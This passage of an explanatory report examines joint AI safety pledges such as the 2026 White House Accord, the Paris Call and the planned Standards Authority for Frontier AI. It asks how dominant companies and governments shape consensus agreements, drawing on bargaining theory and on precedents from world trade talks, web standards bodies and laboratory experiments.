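# Joint safety commitments by AI developers when one party dominates

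## What AI developers have signed together, and how unequal they are

A multi-developer commitment is a safety pledge that several competing AI developers sign or adopt together. The companies that build the most capable AI models have made a handful of these since 2023, mostly at the invitation of governments. They typically promise to test their models, keep them secure and report dangers. Each company agrees to the whole text, but the companies differ enormously in capability, money, computing power and political access. Their unanimous agreement may therefore reflect a joint decision, or what the strongest company wanted and the others were willing to accept.

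The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good place to start. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six company leaders: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) According to the long extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company undertakes to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

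1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes what is broken.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
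4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees to it that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to draw up new standards as models improve. They set no penalty for breaking any of these commitments. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

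### Consensus, dominance and joint action

The Accord resembles a decision made by consensus, since no company at the White House was outvoted. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so each member formally holds a veto. A company that disliked the Accord's text could have declined to sign, but this would have been a veto only if it stopped the Accord for everyone. It is unknown whether the White House would have gone ahead with five companies, so it is unclear whether each of the six could have blocked the Accord or only stayed out of it.

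Formal equality of either kind still allows one party to dominate. The dominant party may be a member, a bloc or a convening government, and it can largely determine the outcome because the others need it more than it needs them. How much a party needs the others depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement.

In the weeks before the signing, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a standards body with federal oversight. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and held that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Meta could therefore accept having no agreement at all. The signed text includes the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Meta's position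 and far from the standards body the other three wanted.

The companies that wanted more from the Accord got less than they had asked for, but this does not establish that Meta dictated it. The White House may have wanted the same outcome as Meta for its own reasons, and Meta also accepted regular meetings on common standards, which fit poorly with Zuckerberg's stated view. The six signatures do not show which companies had wanted more.

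Joint action means several parties acting together on a shared plan or commitment, rather than each doing something similar separately. Most of the Accord is hard to class as joint in this sense. The six companies can each hire an auditor and appoint a board committee separately, and any one of them could continue if the other five stopped. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Only the regular meetings require the companies to act together.

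The last distinction is between binding and ceremonial commitments. A binding commitment, which need not be law, requires more than the signatory would do anyway, lets others check compliance, and has consequences if the signatory breaks it. Signatories publicize a ceremonial commitment but do not change their conduct.

The Accord is weak on consequences and only moderately strong on checking, since each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's own board. The audit layer probably required little new from Anthropic, which had promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access more than two weeks before the signing. A developer without outside evaluators would have more to do. Whether the Accord is ceremonial depends on what the signatories do, and they did not set the first dates for some of its steps until 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration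 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The agreements since 2023

The table compares the Accord with the other main agreements, one of which is still only a plan. Another, the Paris Call of November 2026, brought in a rather different set of companies.

| Agreement | Members | Decision rule | Funding | Means of checking | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023; others later | Each company signs for itself | No common fund | Companies' own public reports; outside testing that each company arranges | None |
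| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Operating board of member firms; voting rule not published | Members' fees | No published procedure for checking members | Not published |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf | Each company signs for itself and sets its own risk limits | No common fund | Each company publishes its safety framework | None |
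| White House Accord (September 2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with the US President | Each company signs for itself; rule for later standards not published | Not published | An outside auditor for each company, reporting to its board | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 10 companies, 6 governments and 4 civil-society groups | Each party signs for itself; open to new signatories | Not published | Independent evaluations; public register of non-sensitive results | None announced |
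| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; membership rules undecided | Not published | Not published | Support for testing, incident reports, certified auditors | Not published |

The sanction column is empty. For the decision-rule column, consensus in the signed texts means that each company signed individually, and nobody has published the rules the companies follow when they later make joint decisions under those texts.

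The Seoul commitments contain the strongest single promise of any agreement signed so far. Sixteen companies made the promise at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Each company undertook to name the level of risk it would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own limit, so the sixteen limits could all differ, and a signatory could satisfy the text with one that it never expects to reach.

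A separate problem with the 2023 White House commitments is that some companies joined after the wording had taken shape. In July of that year, seven companies appeared with President Biden and promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more, including Cohere and Nvidia, signed largely the same text in September. Their consent was real, but their choice was mostly whether to join. An alphabetical list of signatories does not show which companies joined later.

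The newest of these texts is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, which also appears on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron convened the remote meeting that led to it. One early report put the number of companies at seven, but the list in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, has ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

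BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The shutdown promise is more specific than anything in the Accord's four layers. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

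Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row of the table. Google is missing only from Paris. Cohere signed in 2023, in Seoul and in Paris, but it is not part of the Forum, the Accord or the group planning the new standards body. So the smaller developer joins agreements with many signatories but is absent where a few companies settle the details.

### How the companies run the Frontier Model Forum

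The Frontier Model Forum is a standing organisation rather than a text signed once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 as an industry non-profit. It supports safety research, documents good practice and gives its members a way to share information about threats. The member firms, whose conduct is at issue, fund the Forum through fees and decide what it does through their representatives on its operating board.

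Membership is open only to companies the Forum regards as frontier developers, meaning those that build AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The restriction has a sensible basis, since a company without such models has little first-hand knowledge of their dangers. But it also means that the leading companies set the criteria for who may join them.

If every member of the Forum pays the same fee, the burden is heaviest for the smallest members. If members pay according to size, the Forum depends on its largest payers, who can get their wishes noticed without ever voting against anyone. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg calls this sort of thing "invisible weighting", meaning unequal influence that comes from power outside the rules, even though the rules are formally equal. Without a published fee schedule or voting rule, outsiders cannot tell how much of it there is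 in the Forum.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders now want a standards body with more reach. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the strongest AI models before their release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. He expected most of the money to come from industry because testing on that scale needs scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

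People outside the companies took the idea seriously. That same month, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry and the administration might soon converge on a regulator of this type, and that design choices then being made would determine whether it worked.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies were already talking to one another by the time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The essay called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

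By 24 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and had lost its government partner. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, attributes the failure to open opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The two accounts are compatible, since Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), which could have reduced support inside the administration.

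At least one aggregator site has described SAFA as already launched, apparently by mistake. The Information's original report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), said the founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No company announcement or major news report known as of early December 2026 confirms an earlier launch. This report therefore treats SAFA as a plan, and what follows relies largely on unnamed people familiar with it.

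According to 李's summary, SAFA would do four main jobs:

- support third-party testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how each laboratory should carry out the voluntary promises it has already made
- certify independent auditors

That last job would fill a gap in the Accord, which calls for auditors without specifying who qualifies. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubt that the center has the resources to keep up. Nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored it.

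Those under discussion to lead it include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. The group has real standing, but Christiano's inclusion reflects how few people understand frontier models and have no tie to a company that builds them.

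#### Who would be outside

The dispute over SAFA is mostly about who is in it. Its first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many of the developers who release their models openly, although its standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold that SAFA itself would set. Meta may be content to avoid the tests but object to having no say in writing them. Some people in the industry also worry that the standards will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

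This worry fits what the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power, the ability to act without others and, by doing so, worsen their outside options. Suppose that SAFA certifies auditors and that banks and hospitals begin to buy only from developers with a certified audit. A small developer would then have to choose between accepting a standard its rivals wrote and selling to a shrinking market. It could not return to a market without the standard. If it joined SAFA, it would do so willingly but still be worse off than before the standard existed.

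Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the charge more bluntly in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026. He called the arrangement a cartel and accused the large laboratories of seeking looser competition rules under the pretext of protecting the public. He did not deny the risks and agreed that AI needs guardrails, but he disputed who should write them.

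His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three rating firms for use in its capital rules and published no criteria for other firms to qualify. There were still three designated firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

The precedent is good but inexact. The Commission admitted several more firms in the intervening years, and mergers brought the number back down, so restricted entry only partly explains why so few firms remained. More importantly, the rating firms' position rested on a regulator's rule that obliged others to use their grades, and SAFA has no such rule. The comparison would become much closer if a government, or enough large customers, began to require SAFA's approval.

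Cohere also has an interest here, because it competes with all three founders and expensive testing requirements would hurt it more than them. That is a reason to check Gomez's argument, but not to dismiss it. Eight weeks later, Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently does not object to making safety promises with them. This is some evidence that Gomez meant what he said.

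Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt. According to 李, this person thought that a new organisation might not solve the problem at all, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to respond to public worry. On that view, SAFA is more at risk of being merely symbolic than of becoming a cartel. Both critics could be right if SAFA kept competitors out and changed little about how its founders behave.

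### Where dominance comes from

No one party holds every possible source of dominance in AI development, so it helps to consider each source separately. People often talk instead as if one laboratory were "ahead" and could therefore dictate terms.

**Capability.** The lead in capability has passed between laboratories several times since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one laboratory dominates through the quality of its models. A company that leads now but expects to fall behind soon has reason to care about rules that will still apply to it then. Its rivals have little reason to accept harsh terms when they can wait for the lead to change.

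The field can be unequal even if the lead changes hands. First place could pass among three or four companies while everyone else stays permanently behind, which would suggest a dominant bloc rather than a single dominant laboratory. The size of each lead matters as well as how long it lasts, and outsiders can only compare the models they have been able to measure. A company might be further ahead with a model it has not released.

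AI developers' revenues are very unequal. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Cohere's annualised revenue had reached 100 million dollars. The following month, OpenAI put its own at 10 billion, a hundred times as much. Both figures are well over a year old and both companies have grown since, but the figures date from almost the same time, so the ratio is fair. The gap matters for safety agreements because the cost of an outside audit or a dedicated monitoring team does not shrink in proportion to the company. A standard that OpenAI could meet with a negligible share of its budget might take a visible share of a smaller developer's.

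**Computing power.** Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the largest known AI computing cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, held 200,000 of these chips and had hardware worth about 7 billion dollars. That is about seventy times what Cohere was earning in a year. Developers have since built larger clusters.

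Ownership of computing power also creates dependence between companies that are formally equal. Google designs its own AI chips and rents them out, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them. Google is also a shareholder in Anthropic. So in a three-member SAFA, one founder would be a supplier and part-owner of another. There is no public sign that Google has used this position to win an argument about safety standards. But whatever the voting rules, a member that wanted to object would know who supplied its chips.

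**Chip supply.** Nvidia's chips power the vast majority of AI systems, according to CNA's September report. This gives the company leverage over developers that none of them has over the others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is also an informal adviser to Trump. On stage at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, Huang called the recent warnings about AI irresponsible. Trump phoned him during the event, and Huang thanked the president for "seeing through" the warnings.

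Nvidia's interests differ from those of the laboratories. Pacing might relieve a developer that fears its rivals, but it would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia can matter in such a negotiation without having the best model, so a ranking of laboratories by capability would overlook it.

Companies that act first set the definitions, and those that come later mostly accept or refuse them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found the Forum, where the leading companies decide what counts as frontier work, and they would do the same in SAFA. Their advantage comes partly from timing and can outlast a lead in capability. It also has limits, since the three companies wanted federal backing for their standards body and had not got it by early December 2026.

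**The US government may have more visible control over these agreements than any developer.** In early August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the administration kept the resulting rulebook private. According to 李, after the draft order on a standards body stalled, officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government involved itself further. At the end of September the President himself signed the Accord with all six companies. By then the administration had chosen the participants and declined a different arrangement that three of them preferred.

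In Paris, the French government obtained a promise about shutting systems down from ten companies, several of which had no part in the Washington agreements. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven smaller firms. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the governments of the United States and China. Four of the six companies in the Accord have so far promised the French government nothing. The Call remains open, so Google and Meta may still join.

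## How consensus works when members are unequal

Under a consensus rule, all members have equal voting power as it is usually measured. The best-known measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. If the members of a committee support a proposal one at a time, the member whose support turns it from losing to winning is the pivot. A member's score is the share of all possible orders in which it is the pivot.

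The Shapley-Shubik index is useful when votes are unequal. It measures a member's power by the share of possible voting orders in which that member is the pivot, meaning the one whose votes bring the total up to the number needed to pass. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. A is the pivot in four of the six possible orders, and B and C are the pivot in one each. B's 49 votes therefore give it no more power than C gets from a single vote.

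Under unanimity, a proposal passes only when the last member joins, so the last member is always the pivot. Each of n members comes last in 1/n of the orders in which they can join, and so scores 1/n. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would each score one sixth if all six had to agree.

That description of the rule is correct, but it leaves out most of what people mean by power. The index counts how often a member can block a proposal, not what happens afterwards. A veto is a threat to leave everyone without an agreement, so it gives a lot of power to a member that would do well with no agreement and very little to a member that would be ruined.

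### A bargaining example

Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, each have 25 units of whatever they care about. A common safety standard would raise the total from 75 to 100, and all three must agree on its terms, including who bears the costs. A simple solution from bargaining theory is to give each party its outside option and then split the rest equally:

payoff = own outside option + (total value − sum of all outside options) ÷ number of parties

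If failure to agree only means carrying on as before, each developer's outside option is 25 units. That leaves 25 units to share, and each developer ends up with 33.3.

Now suppose A can launch its own standard, and customers would move to it. The outside options become 40 for A and nothing for B and C, which leaves 60 to share, or 20 each. A gets 60 in total, while B and C get 20 each. B and C sign freely because 20 is better than nothing, but they end up below the 25 they started with. Their Shapley–Shubik scores stay at one third each.

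A has gained two advantages here, a better alternative for itself and the ability to make the others' alternative worse. The table separates them.

| Situation | Outside options (A, B, C) | A gets | B and C each get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can act alone | 25, 25, 25 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| A can act alone without hurting the others | 40, 25, 25 | 43.3 | 28.3 |
| A can act alone and the others lose everything | 40, 0, 0 | 60 | 20 |

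In the middle row A demands more, but everyone still gains from the agreement. B and C fall below their starting point only if A's standard would leave each of them with less than 15. A's threat to go alone also has to be credible. If going alone gave A only 20, A would rather keep its current 25, and the others could ignore the threat.

The last row is an example of Gruber's go-it-alone power. According to the Holy Cross Library's description of his *Ruling the World*, members who lose from such an arrangement stay in it because many of the winners would keep benefiting even if the losers left. In one of his cases, the North American Free Trade Agreement, he argues that Mexico's government would have preferred the situation before the United States and Canada made their own trade deal, but that was no longer an option.

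Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with a new insight into why states join such institutions, but disputed his explanation of why the institutions have become stronger and more numerous. I think both points can be right, because the mechanism Gruber describes can be real without being the usual reason for joining. A signature alone doesn't show whether that mechanism was at work. To find out, one has to compare each signatory's position with what it had before the dominant party could act alone, not with what it would have had by refusing to sign.

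*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) derives the equal split from a model of the negotiation itself. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the talks may continue, or they may break down and leave each member with its outside option. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer every other member at least what that member expects to get by rejecting the proposal. On average, each member gets its outside option plus an equal share of the gain. This result doesn't depend on the chance of a breakdown, so a good outside option helps a member just as much when the talks are very unlikely to collapse.

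Under majority rule, the proposer needs only some of the votes and seeks them from the members with the worst alternatives, who will accept the least. A member with a good alternative demands more and often gets left out. A strong outside option therefore helps its holder most reliably under unanimity, which is a problem for the argument that unanimity protects the weak. However, majority voting would help B and C only if A had to accept the result, and a company can leave a voluntary body.

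The same researchers tested the model with groups of three people who had 100 tokens to divide. After each failed proposal, the talks had a one-in-three chance of ending. The players' outside options were 20, 20 and 20 in some games, 0, 20 and 40 in others, and 0, 0 and 60 in the rest. Under unanimity, the player with the best outside option did receive higher offers and earn the most.

But the players were much less willing to accept offers than the theory predicts. Unanimity proposals failed very often, especially when the outside options differed, and players often rejected offers close to the predicted split even when this cost them money. So 60, 20 and 20 is a better guide to who gains than to the exact amounts. The experimenters also fixed the outside options in advance, so no player could improve its own position by damaging someone else's. The experiment therefore tested the value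 of a good alternative, not go-it-alone power.

### How the strongest members closed a trade round

Steinberg developed the idea of invisible weighting by studying world trade talks. Governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947 to lower trade barriers, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over its work in 1995. In practice both have made their main decisions by consensus.

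Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, distinguished two kinds of bargaining under the consensus rule. In law-based bargaining, members rely on the equal standing the rules give them, and the results are roughly even and leave nobody worse off. In power-based bargaining, states also use leverage from outside the rules, above all access to their markets, and the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. Steinberg calls the weighting invisible because the official record shows a consensus in both cases.

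He found that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. This makes sense, because members create hard legal obligations only when they close a round. Between the launch and the close, the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda.

A consensus rule gives every small country a veto. Steinberg, who called the arrangement "organized hypocrisy", argued that powerful states keep it because consensus talks produce information they use in setting the agenda. The rule also lets everyone honour the principle that sovereign states are equal.

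Bargaining power came mainly from market size. Governments offered access to their own markets in return for access to others, so a government with a large market had more to offer and more to withhold. According to *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009), the American economy at first made up about 65 percent of the combined output of GATT members. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40 percent, while the European Community's had passed 20 percent, and the two began to consult each other regularly. They often brought in Canada and Japan, and this group of four, known as the Quad, then presented its decisions to the other members as settled.

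The clearest case is the end of the Uruguay Round, the 1986 to 1994 talks that created the WTO. GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required each member to give all the others its best tariff terms, so a developing country could refuse a new agreement and still sell to America and Europe on the old terms. Most developing countries had used this position to refuse several agreements that the richer members wanted.

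In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a plan they at first called "the power play". They would withdraw from the 1947 GATT, ending their tariff promises to the rest of the world, and sign GATT 1994, a legally separate treaty with the same substance. They would renew those promises under the new treaty, but only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements. Every other government then had to accept all the agreements or lose guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

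The developing countries' veto didn't help them here, because it applied to decisions that members took together under the old treaty, and the United States and the European Community could leave that treaty without anyone's permission. This corresponds to the last row of the bargaining table, where guaranteed market access is the 25 that B and C had thought was safe. Steinberg's general claim is only that power-based bargaining *may* leave some members worse off. Poorer countries also got something from the package, including a court-like system for settling disputes that a stronger country could no longer simply block.

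### Drafts, small meetings and silence

Even when no one threatens to leave, ordinary working methods, such as control of the draft, can favour the stronger members of a consensus body. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, GATT's director-general, put forward a complete text of the Uruguay Round agreements in which he had settled many open points himself. A government that disliked one clause then had to reopen a finished package and explain to all the others why the change justified doing so.

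Influential members can also shape a consensus by negotiating in a small meeting beforehand. WTO directors-general have often invited twenty or thirty delegations to "Green Room" meetings, named after a conference room at the organisation's headquarters. The full membership sees the result later. Excluded governments can still object, but by then the most influential members have already made their concessions to one another.

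The WTO's founding agreement treats a decision as a consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A government that could not afford to send anyone therefore counts as agreeing, and so does one that hated the text but feared the consequences of objecting. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. Holding out alone takes expert staff and a government that can bear the pressure. The absence of objections is therefore weak evidence of support, which matters if people later want to blame every member for the decision.

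According to the same article, consensus favours the status quo. This helps explain the power play, since the two largest members won by acting outside the meetings to change the status quo. For the same reason, in private bodies such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, I would want to know who writes the first draft and who sees it before the others.

### When rules and vetoes hold back the strong

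Pauwelyn (2005) read this history differently from Steinberg, arguing in *The Transformation of World Trade* that law and politics grew together. He borrowed two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman: "exit", here the ease of escaping an obligation, and "voice", a say in decisions. The original GATT had many escape clauses and weak enforcement, so governments could tolerate the majority voting its text provided for. As the obligations became stricter and harder to escape, governments insisted on consensus. On this view, they would not have accepted such obligations without the veto that consensus gave them.

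The effect of a consensus rule can depend heavily on whether consensus is needed to adopt a decision or to block it. *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (Steinberg, 2004) explains that a dispute ruling under GATT took full legal force only if every member agreed, so the losing member could prevent this by objecting. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to block it, which leaves the loser almost no way to escape.

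The second rule did constrain strong members. President George W. Bush withdrew tariffs on imported steel in December 2003 after the United States lost a WTO case over them. However, the European Union, a very large market, had also prepared retaliatory tariffs. A small country that won the same case could not have made as serious a threat.

WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, so the United States still had a veto over appointments. It later blocked new ones, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear cases. Any member could formally have done this, but it is hard to imagine a small one holding out for years against nearly everyone else.

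The Doha Round is better evidence for the view that vetoes matter. Governments launched it in 2001 and never completed it. Steinberg himself gave three reasons for the deadlock:

- The Uruguay Round had ended the arrangement under which developing countries gained access to rich markets without opening their own. Since they now had to offer something, they made demands in return.
- They learned to hold their coalitions together. In earlier talks, a rich country could break up a coalition on a single issue by offering one of its members a better deal. In the Doha talks, developing countries bundled several issues, so that each of them had something to lose by defecting.
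- The United States and the European Community had signed many separate trade agreements, and each of these contained its own most-favoured-nation promise. By 2009 the Community's agreements covered about 40 countries, and the United States had agreements with 15.

The third reason fits the bargaining example well. If the two largest members had left the WTO and set up a replacement, their partners would have kept their access under the separate agreements. A had unintentionally given B and C something it could not take away by walking out. A smaller AI developer would have similar protection if its customers accepted safety certificates from several competing bodies.

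The developing countries could block proposals they disliked, but they could not get their own proposals past richer members. Pauwelyn adds that the insistence on consensus held up reforms that would have made the system fairer to developing countries. Governments that wanted new trade deals made them outside the WTO, and Steinberg counted about 400 preferential agreements since its creation.

### The browser makers and the web consortium

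Companies can make the same kind of move without a treaty, as they did with HTML, the language used to write web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, develops web standards by consensus among its member organisations. Around 2000 it decided that the web should move to a stricter language called XHTML, whose second version would not have been compatible with existing pages.

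The browser makers Mozilla and Opera wanted to extend ordinary HTML instead. They proposed this at a W3C workshop in June 2004, and the participants voted it down in a straw poll. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), which began writing what became HTML5.

The browser makers could do this because a web standard has no effect until browsers support it. The W3C could finish its new language, but nobody would have a reason to write pages in it if browsers did not display them. The W3C therefore needed the browser makers' software much more than they needed its approval.

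The W3C gave way in stages. In October 2006 Berners-Lee publicly admitted that the attempt to move the whole web to the stricter approach had not worked. The next year, a new W3C group adopted the WHATWG's draft as its starting point. In 2009 the W3C announced that it would stop work on XHTML 2.

For a while the two bodies worked on largely the same HTML text, with the same editor, but the WHATWG wanted a "living standard" that its editors could update continually, while the W3C wanted fixed versions that its members could review and cover with patent promises. The documents diverged from about 2012, and the W3C published its own HTML5 in 2014. Browser and website developers then had two official texts that differed slightly.

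In December 2017 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla gave the WHATWG a formal steering group and a patent policy, which removed one of the better reasons for preferring the W3C. In 2018 the four companies objected to the W3C's plan to issue its own version of the DOM, a related standard for how programs change a page. The dispute ended in May 2019, when the two bodies agreed that the WHATWG would develop HTML and the DOM and the W3C would stop publishing competing versions. W3C members could still raise problems and suggest changes, and the W3C could endorse snapshots of the WHATWG's text as its own recommendations.

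The W3C agreed to this only after 15 years in which its alternative to agreeing had steadily worsened. That looks like go-it-alone power, but it is much less clear here than in the bargaining example that the weaker side's members lost anything by the final agreement. They got one standard instead of two, and existing web pages kept working, which the W3C's original plan had put at risk. The browser makers dominated the outcome, and they were probably right on the main technical question.

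The WHATWG is also fairly open about whose support matters. Anyone can propose a change, but a new feature normally needs support from at least two browser engine makers and no strong objection from another. Because this unequal influence is written into the rules, outsiders can at least see it and argue about it.

The largest AI developers have a similar advantage over any safety body. If they ignored a standard for frontier models, it would have little effect, as happened with XHTML 2. However, a government could make a safety standard compulsory, which was never likely for XHTML.

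### Weighing objections instead of counting heads

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, uses a different method, called "rough consensus". People take part as individuals, and there is no formal membership. They discuss a proposal, mostly by email, and the chair of the working group judges whether they agree enough. At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea to gauge support without counting votes.

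In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, a 2014 guidance document, Pete Resnick explains that the group must consider every objection seriously but need not satisfy every objector. A hundred supporters may not be enough for rough consensus if five people have pointed out a real flaw that nobody has answered, while five supporters may be enough if a hundred people object without raising anything new.

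Under a strict consensus rule, a strong member can block a proposal without giving a reason, while a weak member with a good reason may be afraid to speak. Under rough consensus, a refusal without reasons doesn't count, and a good technical objection should count no matter who makes it. The outcome then depends heavily on the chair's judgment, although participants can appeal. Large companies still have an advantage because they can pay more engineers to write drafts and follow long discussions.

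Rough consensus does not prevent a dominant member from acting alone. Google designed a protocol called QUIC to speed up web connections, and by 2013 it was testing the protocol between its Chrome browser and its own servers. The IETF did not set up a QUIC working group until 2016. By the time the group published its standard in 2021, the protocol had changed so much that it was incompatible with Google's original version. Google chose the subject and the starting point, but other engineers strongly influenced the result.

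I doubt the method would transfer easily to AI safety. Protocol engineers can usually test whether a claimed flaw is real, but an objection to a risk threshold may rest on confidential test results or on a guess about a model nobody has built yet. A chair who cannot check the reasons may give more weight to the companies with the best reputations.

### Experiments on agreeing a common minimum

Economists have tested a simple form of consensus in the laboratory. Each player proposes a minimum contribution to a shared project, and the lowest proposal becomes binding on everyone. Players may then give more. Any player can therefore veto a higher minimum by proposing a lower one.

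Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg. They played in groups of ten for ten rounds, and each player could contribute between 0 and 100 points per round. A player's payoff was ten times the group's total contribution, minus the square of the player's own contribution. A player maximizes their own payoff by giving 5, while the group's total payoff is highest if everyone gives 50.

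The minimum rule gives equal players a good reason to propose 50. If someone else proposes less, your higher proposal doesn't change what you contribute. If yours is the lowest, raising it towards 50 makes everyone give more, and you gain more from their extra contributions than you lose by increasing your own.

Students gave 12.3 points on average with no rule, compared with 22.1 under the minimum rule. The gap grew over time, and in the last five rounds the averages were 8.9 and 27.5. The improvement is large, but 27.5 is still far below 50. Some groups reached the best level, while others stayed low because some members kept making low proposals. With only ten groups under each rule, the overall difference was only weakly significant in the group-level test.

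Other groups could choose whether to join an agreement at all:

| Rule for those who joined | Average number of members, out of 10 | Average contribution of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level, the best for the members as a group | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Half of that level | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| The lowest level proposed by any member | 5.1 | 14.8 |

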